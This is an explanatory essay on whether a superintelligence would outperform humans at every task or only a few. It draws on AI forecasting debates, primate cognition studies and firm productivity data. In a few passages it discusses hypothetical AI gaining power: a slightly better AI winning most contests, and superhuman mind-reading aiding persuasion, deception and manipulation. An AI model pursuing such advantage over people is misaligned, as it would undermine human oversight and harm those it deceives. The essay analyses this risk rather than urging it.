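# Would a superintelligence be far better than humans at every task, or only at a few?

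## The claim, the counter-argument and how to measure "much better"

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, usually a machine, that far outperforms humans at intellectual work. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later supplied the definition that most writers on the subject now follow. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) quotes it from Bostrom's book: an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A pocket calculator does not qualify because it outperforms people only at arithmetic. A machine that surpassed the best living chemist, barrister, chess player and novelist at their own work would come much closer to meeting the definition.

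Taken literally, the definition makes a superintelligence far better than humans at nearly every task, so the dispute is over whether anything could meet it. If many tasks leave little room to improve on human performance, no mind can greatly exceed humans at virtually all tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2016 reference entry *Superintelligent* allows for this. It requires a superintelligence to be strongly superhuman in every cognitive domain or, failing that, optimal, so a machine isn't disqualified because it can only draw at noughts and crosses. By his definition, a superintelligence could be barely better than people at many tasks, as long as no better performance was possible.

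Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* concerns AI that modestly exceeds people at almost all economically meaningful tasks, which is a lower bar than Bostrom's. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a higher bar, reserving "superintelligence" for capability beyond that of large collections of top experts working together. A contributor to the online discussion *Why are we giving up on plain "superintelligence" so quickly?* similarly distinguishes a machine smarter than any human from one smarter than humanity as a whole.

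Surpassing the best individual human can be close to surpassing all of humanity. Katja Grace gives an example in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a 2022 essay on weak points in the argument that AI could destroy humanity. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but none can solve a ten, then human society cannot solve a ten either. The first machine to solve one would slightly surpass the best individual and, at the same moment, surpass all of humanity.

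### Headroom, ceilings and irreducible error

The ceiling of a task is the best performance possible for any mind with a given amount of information, time and equipment. Diagnosis by telephone has a ceiling because callers describe some illnesses in identical words, and no doctor, however clever, could tell those illnesses apart. A blood sample would raise the ceiling. Headroom is the distance between the ceiling and the best human performance. Long multiplication in the head has plenty of headroom, since even gifted people are slow and make mistakes.

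Irreducible error is the error that remains even for a perfect reasoner. Someone who guesses the roll of a fair die will be wrong five times in six, however intelligent they are. That error comes from chance, but irreducible error can also come from missing information. If a cheque is in one of two sealed envelopes, its location is already settled, but reasoning alone will not reveal it.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives two opposite reasons why a task can leave little room to do better than humans. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, and a superintelligence playing against a careful person would draw too. Or the task may be so hard that no mind does it well. For example, a child and a superintelligence would both call coin tosses correctly half the time. The paper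 concentrates on hard tasks of this kind, and its standard example is predicting the weather more than about ten days ahead.

Grace's example of fork design fits neither description neatly. People still design slightly better forks, but most of a fork's value comes from having prongs on a handle. A more skilled machine might improve forks much faster than human designers do, but with almost no benefit left to add, it might never produce one that is twice as useful.

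She also expects a lot of headroom in tasks that people do by roundabout methods. For example, she suspects that she thinks about macroeconomics with intuitions meant for water. She expects the same in tasks where thinking time is the bottleneck and doing the work twice as fast is twice as good. Those gains are in throughput, the amount of output in a given time, rather than in the quality of each piece. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, to use an example from AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, but each patient doesn't necessarily get better therapy.

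Contests are another category on Grace's list. In a contest, performance matters only relative to an opponent's, so extra skill stays useful as long as the opponent keeps improving. Many contests between people depend on theory of mind, or "mind-reading", which is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and to predict from that what they will do. If Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and her brother moves them while she is out, an onlooker with a theory of mind expects Anna to look in the drawer. How far this skill can improve beyond the human level is an open question, and it matters because bargaining, persuasion and deception all depend on the skill.

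### Three views of how far ahead a superintelligence could be

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect modest gains in most tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predict that there are relatively few real-world cognitive tasks in which AI will "blow past human performance" as it has in chess. They attribute computers' dominance in chess to speed. They argue that most work does not need rapid sequential calculation or fast reactions, and that where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and stay in charge of the rest.

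Narayanan and Kapoor think that in many other areas irreducible error is high and people are already close to the limit. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They concede that these predictions need to be somewhat more precise, because it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as limited patience. If a machine persuades more people simply because it doesn't get tired of the conversation, readers will disagree about whether that refutes the prediction or only reflects a known human weakness.

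Others held similar views earlier. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* contrasts Bostrom and Yudkowsky with Anderson and Lawrence, who held that the world's complexity limits prediction and therefore intelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the usual comparison of AI with unaided people, because they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. Grace had made a similar point about art. An AI agent that made pictures would be much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use image generators. The 2026 reply *AI is not normal technology* calls the claim true by construction, because treating "human plus AI" as the unit credits the human with every improvement in the AI. That objection is right about headroom, which depends on what the best possible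 performer could do, regardless of who owns it. For the question of who stays in control, the relevant comparison is with people who use AI, but only while they still contribute something to the team.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom, by contrast, expect large gains nearly everywhere. Their argument starts from gaps that already exist. In a passage that Sotos cites, Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might be to us as we are to beetles. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, describes two of the forms he distinguishes. A "quality superintelligence" would do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people do work that other animals cannot. A "collective superintelligence" would be many smaller intellects working together. Companies come closest to the collective kind, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*, but Bostrom keeps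 the term for systems far more powerful than any existing group of people.

*Plenty of Room Above Us* argues that there is a lot of room above the human level because that level is an accident of evolution, which depended on things like the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. The most direct answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts fast AI progress. The group accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. It also argues that there is no single human level. The best performer in a village of 100 loses to the best in a city of a million, who loses to the best in the world, and better methods then raise the record again. An observer in 1980 would have taken professional pundits for the upper limit of forecasting,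 and an observer in 2010 would have said the same of the best individual amateurs. The group compares assuming that today's record is the limit to clocking the fastest human runner at 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing in the universe goes faster.

This reply works well against anyone who takes the human record as evidence of a ceiling, but it does less to show that the ceiling is high. The group adds that evolution on the savanna never selected for accurate forecasting, so people are unlikely to have reached the maximum. But people can reach the maximum at a task evolution never selected for if that maximum is low. They call coin tosses as well as anything can, for example. The comparison with running is persuasive because physicists know independently how fast things can move. Nobody has a comparable figure for most intellectual tasks, and the group grants that people are plausibly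 near the limit in forecasting.

*AI is not normal technology* supports the argument with the example of predicting protein structure, where human methods levelled off at about 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The limit lay in the human methods rather than the task, and raw speed does not explain how AlphaFold passed it. Am I Stronger Yet?'s *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* gives a related answer to Narayanan and Kapoor. It notes that today's chess programs combine fast search with neural networks that supply something like judgement, and suggests that more and more problems are coming to resemble chess.

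Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence would have limits to its knowledge and power, but he argues that having limits doesn't make something safe. The heat of a supernova is also limited, and a flame-retardant suit still wouldn't protect anyone from it. His argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity either. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, he and his co-author Nate Soares write that if one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, there may be no saying who is smarter, but the comparison is no longer hard if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand. They are concerned with machines surpassing people at skills of great practical importance.

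A third possibility is that the gains are concentrated in a few skills, chiefly mind-reading. Sotos calls a system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains a "savant", and his examples are the pocket calculator and the protein-folding predictor. He does not say that a very advanced AI would turn out this way, and he does not single out mind-reading. The mind-reading version appears to have no well-known advocate and is best treated as an inference. If people outdo other apes chiefly in social understanding, a step beyond people might bring gains in the same area. A machine that could tell what everyone around it believed and wanted would have an advantage in any activity that involves people, even if it were a mediocre engineer.

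Both steps can be doubted. An advantage in one jump between species may not recur in the next, and human behaviour may itself be hard to predict. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaotic processes in the brain, which magnify tiny uncertainties, make some important aspects of behaviour impossible to predict. They add that this would make precise, long-term manipulation of a person harder even for a superintelligence.

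On both the concentrated-gains view and Narayanan and Kapoor's, gains would be large at a few tasks and small elsewhere. The views differ on which tasks those are and how much else depends on them. The opposite of both is uniform gains, meaning improvement of similar size on nearly all tasks.

### The same gain on different scales

All of these views are stated in words like "modest" and "far ahead", which mean little without a scale. If a person gets 99% of answers right and a machine gets 99.9% right, the machine's accuracy is only 0.9 percentage points higher, but it makes a tenth as many errors.

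| Measure | Person | Machine | How the gain looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in 1,000 | 990 | 999 | Under 1% better |
| Errors in 1,000 | 10 | 1 | Ten times better |
| Chance of 100 steps in a row with no error | 37% | 90% | About 2.5 times better |
| Chance of 1,000 steps in a row with no error | 0.004% | 37% | Over 8,000 times better |

Each row describes the same two performers. The figures in the last two rows are the chance of success on one step raised to the power of the number of steps (0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37). They fit jobs in which one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The first row may be more accurate for jobs in which someone checks the work at every stage.

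Gregory Lewis, in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), argues that the difficulty is more basic than the choice of units. Each degree on a thermometer marks the same increase in temperature, but each point on a test may not mark the same increase in ability. Scores can therefore rank performers without showing how far apart they are. If one pupil scores six out of ten in mathematics and another scores four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call her 50% better.

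Lewis applies this to the "time horizon", a popular measure of AI progress from the evaluation group METR. A model's horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that update would have been a bigger advance than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this hard to believe and suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so each doubling of the horizon is an equal step in ability. He leaves open the possibility that ability really is proportional to the horizon and that everyday impressions make the differences seem smaller than they are.

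The size of the differences between people also depends on the scale used. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* equates the range of human IQ, about 45 points either side of the average, with close to a hundredfold difference in the effective computing power used to train an AI model. Two writers can therefore agree about how capable people are, yet one may call the human range narrow while the other calls it a factor of a hundred.

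Performance can also be measured by what the performer gains from it. Lewis notes that the best footballers are ahead of the rest by orders of magnitude in championships and lifetime earnings, but their physical advantage is much smaller. Zinedine Zidane, for example, did not run ten times faster or kick the ball ten times harder than an ordinary professional. One explanation Lewis considers is that football is a tournament, in which the winners take nearly all the rewards even if they are only marginally better.

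### A player who wins 52% of the time

A small calculation shows how that can happen. Two players play many independent rounds with no draws, and the stronger player wins each round with probability 0.52. Her advantage is barely noticeable in a single round. Over 1,001 rounds, she can expect about 520.5 wins, with a standard deviation of √(1,001 × 0.52 × 0.48), or 15.8. She needs 501 wins for a majority, which is roughly 1.27 standard deviations below her expected total, so the normal approximation gives her a 90% chance of finishing ahead. Over 101 rounds, her chance of finishing ahead is 66%. Over 10,001 rounds, her chance of losing is about 3 in 100,000.

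Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which convert a gap in points into a chance of winning. If we rate each round as a game, the stronger player here is 14 points ahead, a gap that few spectators would notice. The lead grows to about 375 points if we instead rate each match of 1,001 rounds as one game.

How the prize is paid matters as much as the number of rounds. If the loser of each round pays the winner £1, the stronger player gains an average of four pence a round and ends up about £40 ahead. If a single prize of £1,001 goes to whoever wins more rounds, her 90% chance of winning it is worth around £900.

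So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will be only slightly better than people at most tasks, a superintelligence could still win most of what it competes for. Lawsuits, financial trading and attacks on computer networks all involve long runs of small decisions, and in many of them the side that comes out ahead takes most of the gains. Narayanan and Kapoor say that control becomes much more tractable if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance, but their case for safety also relies on slow adoption, auditing and monitoring, and limits on the power people give AI systems. Judging by the arithmetic, safety would have to depend heavily on these other factors.

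It also does not show that such a machine would be dangerous. Real rounds are rarely independent, and if one piece of luck decides all 1,001 of them, the stronger player's chance of winning overall falls back to 52%. Losers also copy winners. In most human affairs, other people have some say in whether the rounds continue and what is at stake, since they can change the rules or refuse to play. Grace points out that money, allies and evident trustworthiness also help in gaining power, and that cleverer parties regularly fail to take control of less clever ones.

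## Humans and chimpanzees: where the gap between species lies

Those who expect a superintelligence to be far ahead almost everywhere often start from the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The two species had a common ancestor five to seven million years ago, and their DNA differs by about 1.2%, according to Matsuzawa (2021), in *Primate Memory*, an essay on his decades of work with chimpanzees. Yet humans decide what happens to the forests where chimpanzees live, and chimpanzees have no comparable say over human cities. The argument from this gap has five steps:

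1. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same plan, although the human brain is roughly three times as large.
2. Humans build nuclear power stations and spacecraft. Chimpanzees build nothing of the kind.
3. Evolution had only a few million years in which to separate the two species, and it works by adding a few genes at a time. It had no chance to develop a separate ability for chemistry, another for metallurgy and another for law.
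4. A modest change in a mind can therefore improve results at a huge number of tasks at once.
5. A further change of similar size could put a machine as far ahead of humans as humans are ahead of chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this comparison in a long written exchange. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, expects smoother AI progress than Yudkowsky does. Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human effect on the environment. For example, he notes that chimpanzees don't build spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon. In his view, the human brain evolved for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, and turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics.

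The fifth step doesn't follow from the other four. The size of the gap between chimpanzees and humans doesn't show how much further ability can rise above ours. At noughts and crosses, for example, a careful person is far better than any chimpanzee but already plays perfectly. The first four steps still count against the view that minds of similar design must achieve similar things.

### How wide is the human range?

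Yudkowsky draws another conclusion from the same comparison in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), where he places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein along a line. He puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side near the left, not at opposite ends as everyday experience suggests, and the line continues a long way to the right. He argues that both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that Einstein's brain had at best some minor genetic "engine tweaks". When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

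If Yudkowsky's diagram is correct, an AI that had reached the level of a dull person might need only a little more improvement to pass every genius. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, however, gives evidence that the human range is wide. A 1957 study by Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. All of these people were already skilled enough to be in the field. Machines have also taken a long time to cross the human range in board games, and Go programs needed about 25 years to cover most of it. At the quiz game Jeopardy, a machine went from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best in two or three years, but AI Impacts thinks that going from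 beginner to best would have taken at least a decade.

Yudkowsky compares the designs of brains, whereas AI Impacts compares how well people perform. His own argument about species is a reason to keep design and performance separate, because it relies on a small change in design having an enormous effect on performance. If that can happen between species, it might also happen between two people, so the similarity of their brains would not show that they perform alike. AI Impacts similarly points out that the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners, though their bodies are nearly identical in design.

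AI Impacts does not think we can learn much about how hard it is to build a better mind from how widely human ability varies. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, and some of them impair thinking. Similarly, breaking a random part of a working machine usually makes it worse, but this teaches an engineer little about how to improve it. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the apparent level of a village idiot to Einstein's, but he says he was not wrong about the amount of room above them both.

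Scott Alexander tried to reconcile the two positions on his blog, Slate Star Codex. One measure he considered was the encephalization quotient, which relates the size of an animal's brain to the size of its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Chimpanzees score five times as high as mice, while humans score only three times as high as chimpanzees. In points, however, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger, at five compared with two.

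Alexander then imagined an IQ scale for all animals on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The numbers are invented, but on such a scale every person can be far above every chimpanzee even though the human range is much wider than the distance from a mouse to a chimpanzee. So Yudkowsky's argument about species doesn't depend on the human range being narrow.

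### Sixteen tasks for children and apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested two explanations of how humans and apes differ in intelligence. If humans are more intelligent in general, they should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If humans differ mainly in the social skills that let small children learn from the people around them, then at some age children should be no better than apes at dealing with objects but already well ahead on social tasks.

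The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 children aged two and a half from a German city. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the orangutans six. All the apes had grown up in close contact with human keepers. The children had been talking for about a year and were years away from starting school. Each subject did every task, which took three to five hours in total over several days. In most tasks an experimenter sat behind a table, facing the subject through a window or a mesh panel. To choose between hiding places, the subject pointed by putting a finger through a hole.

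Ten of the tasks were about the physical world and six were about other minds. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Task | What the subject had to do | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial memory | Find a reward again | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Object permanence | Track a reward that moved out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Rotation | Track a reward after a rotation | 55 | 56 | 46 |
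| Transposition | Track a reward that changed places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Relative numbers | Tell which quantity was larger | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Addition | Do the same after the experimenter added more | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Noise | Find a reward from the sound it made | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Shape | Find a reward from how it altered the look of its cover | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Tool use | Fetch a distant reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
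| Tool properties | Tell a working tool from a useless one | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| **Physical tasks overall** | | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Social learning | Solve a problem after watching the solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Comprehension | Use someone's cues to find a reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Pointing | Gesture to obtain a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Attentional state | Pick a gesture to suit what the other person was attending to | 59 | 34 | 26 |
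| Gaze following | Look where someone else was looking | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Intentions | Work out what someone was trying and failing to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| **Social tasks overall** | | **74** | **36** | **33** |

The children and the chimpanzees tied on average on the physical tasks, while on the social tasks the children were right about twice as often as either ape species. This doesn't fit well with uniform gains across tasks. Among the physical tasks, the children were better at four and the chimpanzees at three, including using a stick, which each subject tried only once. The children did well when they had to infer a cause they could not see. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the human speciality may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's beliefs and wishes.

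Much of the children's social lead over the chimpanzees comes from one task, which tested whether they could copy a solution. The overall social score gives equal weight to social learning, communication and theory of mind, and the social learning part consisted of three trials of that task. Without that part, the gap falls from 38 percentage points to about 20, which is still a clear lead. The children were much further ahead at copying a solution than at reading intentions.

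The percentages are also a poor guide to the size of any gap, because a subject who guessed would be right a third or half of the time on some tasks, while guessing was no help on others.

The tie on physical tasks is partly due to the children's age. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) quotes the journal Science as saying that the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. So the study doesn't show that humans and chimpanzees are equally good with objects. An adult plumber understands hidden causes far better than any ape, but we can't tell from the children's scores how much of that advantage comes from teaching and how much from brain growth after the age of two and a half.

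Humans designed and ran all the tests, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that subjects performed differently with a human partner than with one of their own species. The apes were also bolder than the children with unfamiliar people and objects, so shyness does not explain the apes' low scores.

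Results from other animals make the tie between children and chimpanzees harder to interpret. By 2020, researchers had given all or part of the same set of tests to ten more primate species and to parrots, according to the review *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that they did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reported a similar result for birds. An ape's larger brain may be of little use on such tasks, or the tasks may be too crude to detect what it is useful for, in which case the tie is weaker evidence than it looks. The tasks can detect some differences between species, since they did separate chimpanzees from orangutans on physical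 cognition.

### Ayumu and the students

For a time it looked as if chimpanzees were better than people at one kind of thinking. At Kyoto University, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed five numerals at random places on a touchscreen and then covered them with white squares. The subject had to touch the squares in the ascending order of the hidden numerals. Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans* reported that three pairs of chimpanzee mothers and their young took part, along with nine university students. When the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu was right nearly 80% of the time and the students about 40%, according to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*. Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees had a better working memory for numerals than human adults. (Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind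 while using it.)

Ayumu had practised the task over many sessions, and the students had not practised at all. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people some practice, and both reached Ayumu's accuracy. Collins (2024) recounts in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* that Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two students until they did better than Ayumu. Collins wrote the post to correct the original claim, which he had spread in 2012.

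Matsuzawa replies that no practised human has matched Ayumu on nine numerals. That may be true, but it is still hard to give humans as much practice. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (Muramatsu and Matsuzawa, 2023) describes a later project in which Ayumu and his mother came to the test booth on 630 days. At four to six sessions a day with 50 trials in each, that is well over 100,000 trials. This training came after the 2007 result and much of it did not test memory, but few human volunteers would train for nearly as long.

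Other tests give conflicting estimates of chimpanzees' working memory. Collins cites a 2022 review that puts it at two items, give or take one, similar to that of a child of four or five and well below a human adult's. But The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes a task in which chimpanzees had to avoid returning to boxes they had already chosen. The best performers remembered at least four boxes, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven.

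So chimpanzees probably don't have better memories than humans. But on Ayumu's original task, a chimpanzee and a university student were close enough that practice determined which did better, whereas practice would not bring a chimpanzee any closer to building a power station.

### The social brain and cultural intelligence

A large brain uses a lot of energy, so it must have given its owners some advantage. According to the social brain hypothesis, also known as the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, primates evolved intelligence mainly to deal with one another. An animal in a group has to keep allies and anticipate rivals, and it sometimes benefits from deceiving them. Unlike finding fruit, outwitting rivals gets harder as the whole species becomes cleverer, which could keep up the pressure for larger brains over many generations.

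The main evidence is that primate species with a relatively large neocortex, the brain's outer layer, tend to live in larger groups and groom in larger circles. As Herrmann and colleagues point out, this correlation does not show which skills the extra brain tissue provides. Finding food might also have favoured larger brains, because primates need to remember where and when fruit ripens, and many have to extract food from places that are hard to reach. *The lemur baseline* (2020) notes that these hypotheses do not exclude one another.

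If social life made primates clever, apes should have at least some theory of mind, and there is evidence that they do. One test resembles the case of Anna, whose brother moved her keys while she was out. The review *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020) reports that chimpanzees watching a person in Anna's position reliably look towards where that person wrongly believes the object is, even though the chimpanzees know it is no longer there. It also reports that chimpanzees take account of what others can see and direct information to group members who lack it.

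The review calls this understanding of false beliefs implicit because the evidence comes from where the chimpanzees look. Chimpanzees might also manage the task without any concept of belief, by using a simple rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them". But if the result stands, the basic ability to track a mistaken belief is not unique to humans. The 2007 study does not settle the question, because its two theory-of-mind tasks were about gaze and intentions, not false beliefs.

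According to the narrower cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans are set apart by early skills for learning from others, which give a child access to what the group already knows. Tomasello (2007), one of the researchers behind the study of children and apes, attributes the difference in human cognition to people learning through one another and collaborating, "not more individual brainpower". Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

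The most direct evidence for this view is that the children scored 86% on social learning and the chimpanzees 10%. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) also supports it. The researchers compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Both groups lived in zoos under similar conditions, and the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. The researchers' explanation is that chances to learn from others lead evolution to favour animals that learn well, including when they are alone. This makes cultural ability harder to separate from individual ability, because cultural ability may increase individual ability over many generations.

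Dogs complicate any simple version of the hypothesis. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. Dogs have lived among humans for thousands of years without accumulating technology, so skill at reading human signals can't be enough by itself to produce it.

### Does the power belong to the individual?

If the cultural hypothesis is correct, humans are more powerful than chimpanzees because of what they learn from one another, not because individual humans are better at solving problems. A person alone in a forest who had never learned anything from anyone would have no fire or language, and might live little better than a chimpanzee. Pope stresses in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that what other animals learn is lost when they die, so each generation passes on only its genes. Humans also pass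 on what they have learned, and each generation adds to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They object to placing species on a single scale of intelligence and argue that power, the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. By that standard they are "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology, and almost none of the difference comes from better brains.

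Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of today's humans with earlier humans is a good argument against inferring the quality of a mind from the power of its owner. But it doesn't explain why chimpanzees have no comparable technology of their own, because earlier humans already had the kind of brain that could accumulate knowledge.

Christiano, quoted in Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), explains the gap by what evolution was selecting for. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so evolution was hardly selecting for these abilities, and simple changes may have been enough to make chimpanzees much better at all three. Evolution also cannot select for a trait because of its future benefits. Culture greatly benefits a group over many generations, but an individual gains far less from passing on what it knows. On this account,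 humans pulled ahead suddenly because evolution was late to make improvements that had long been available. Developers who select for useful abilities from the start should see steadier progress.

Ngo gives a reason why culture might take off suddenly even if evolution had favoured it throughout. Suppose each generation copies a skill correctly with probability p, and the skill dies out at the first failure. It then lasts an average of 1/(1 − p) generations, counting the one that invented it. That is 10 generations at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A small improvement in copying can therefore determine whether a useful trick disappears or survives long enough for someone to improve it, even if each individual's ability to solve new problems barely changes.

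Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals have no advanced culture. He gives a 40% chance that the main reason is that culture is of little use to animals with weaker general and social skills, 45% that evolution did not select for culture directly (the explanation closest to Christiano's view), and 15% that culture was too complex for them to acquire. He calls these estimates very rough, and they show how little we can conclude from human success alone.

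Yudkowsky replies to Christiano that chimpanzees lack generality. Building a nuclear power station requires physics, chemistry and metallurgy, which no animal evolved to do. Humans managed it with additional "cognitive tech" that required no change to the brain. He accepts that culture contributed much to this, but holds that only a mind like ours could have created or used that culture.

The Kyoto chimpanzees are a partial test of this, because they were surrounded by human culture. Ayumu's mother, Ai, learned to label five red pencils by pressing the keys for "red", "pencil" and "5". Between 2011 and 2014, six chimpanzees who already knew the order of the numerals from 1 to 9 spent three years and eight months learning to continue to 19. One of them, Pal, mastered two-digit numerals. But a child with the same teachers would have gone on to arithmetic and much else, so access to culture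 is not enough, and the difference must lie partly in the individual mind.

Yudkowsky is right about that much, but that does not show that each human is far better than a chimpanzee at solving every kind of problem unaided. The difference could lie mainly in how well people learn from others, especially through language. The evidence from small children fits this explanation better than general superiority, although the doubts about the test battery and the choice of age make it far from conclusive.

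This kind of advantage in a few skills spreads to others over time. The children in the 2007 study were ahead of chimpanzees mainly on social tasks, but as adults they would outperform any chimpanzee at physics, farming or medicine, because they would have spent years learning from other people. Comparing the species at age two and a half would support the idea that gains come in a few skills, while comparing them at thirty would seem to support gains almost everywhere. Humans gained this wider advantage only by having many other people to learn from and thousands of years to accumulate knowledge.

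## Organisations and individuals: how much many minds add

Companies and governments routinely work on a scale that no individual could match. AISafety.info gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. At its peak in the 1960s, the Apollo programme had about 400,000 people working on it. One person would need about 400,000 years to work as many hours as they did in one year, and would also have to master rocket engines, spacesuits, orbital mechanics and much else.

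A machine that could do everything a large organisation does would be far ahead of any person, even if no part of it were cleverer than a competent engineer. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that organisations are already intelligent, if we count their computers as part of them. Economists can model them as having preferences, and they are good at satisfying those preferences.

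The same post mentions an objection from the AI-risk researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who thought organisations are less versatile than people. A carmaker is not better than the average person at writing songs, for example. It could hire a good songwriter, but its songs would only be as good as that songwriter's. An organisation falls short of Bostrom's definition because it exceeds the best individual only at tasks where many people can do better than one.

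### How much better is a well-run firm?

Comparing Apollo with a lone engineer mixes the effect of having more people with the effect of organising them well. Economists can partly separate the two by measuring total factor productivity, which is a firm's output divided by a weighted total of the labour, equipment and materials it uses. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that in American manufacturing, a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry makes on average 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In an industry where the spread is one standard deviation wider than average, the ratio is about 2.3. Other researchers have found ratios above five in China and India.

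Good management explains some of this. In 2007 the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored 732 manufacturers in America and Europe on practices such as setting targets and tracking performance, and firms with higher scores were more productive. In a later experiment in India, Bloom and other colleagues gave free management consulting to some textile plants but not to others. Productivity in the plants that received it rose by 17% in the first year. This is good evidence that management matters, but the effect is far smaller than the gap between the best and worst plants.

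Some of the measured gap has nothing to do with how well a firm is organised. Syverson calls total factor productivity a measure of our ignorance, because it includes every influence on output that isn't in the data. Most studies also measure output by revenue, so a firm that charges high prices because it has few competitors looks efficient. Better staff account for another part of the gap. Fox and Smeets (2011), in *Does Input Quality Drive Measured Differences in Firm Productivity?*, compared firms in eight Danish industries. After they adjusted for workers' experience, schooling and pay, the ratio of productivity at the 90th percentile to that at the 10th fell from 3.27 to 2.68.

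Gaps in total output are far larger, but they come mostly from size. If a retail chain has two million employees and is twice as productive per employee as a shop with ten, it sells 400,000 times as much. Having more staff accounts for a factor of 200,000, and using them better for only a factor of two. Size also makes possible some feats that smaller groups cannot achieve separately. A thousand firms with 400 engineers each would together employ as many people as Apollo did, but none of them would reach the Moon.

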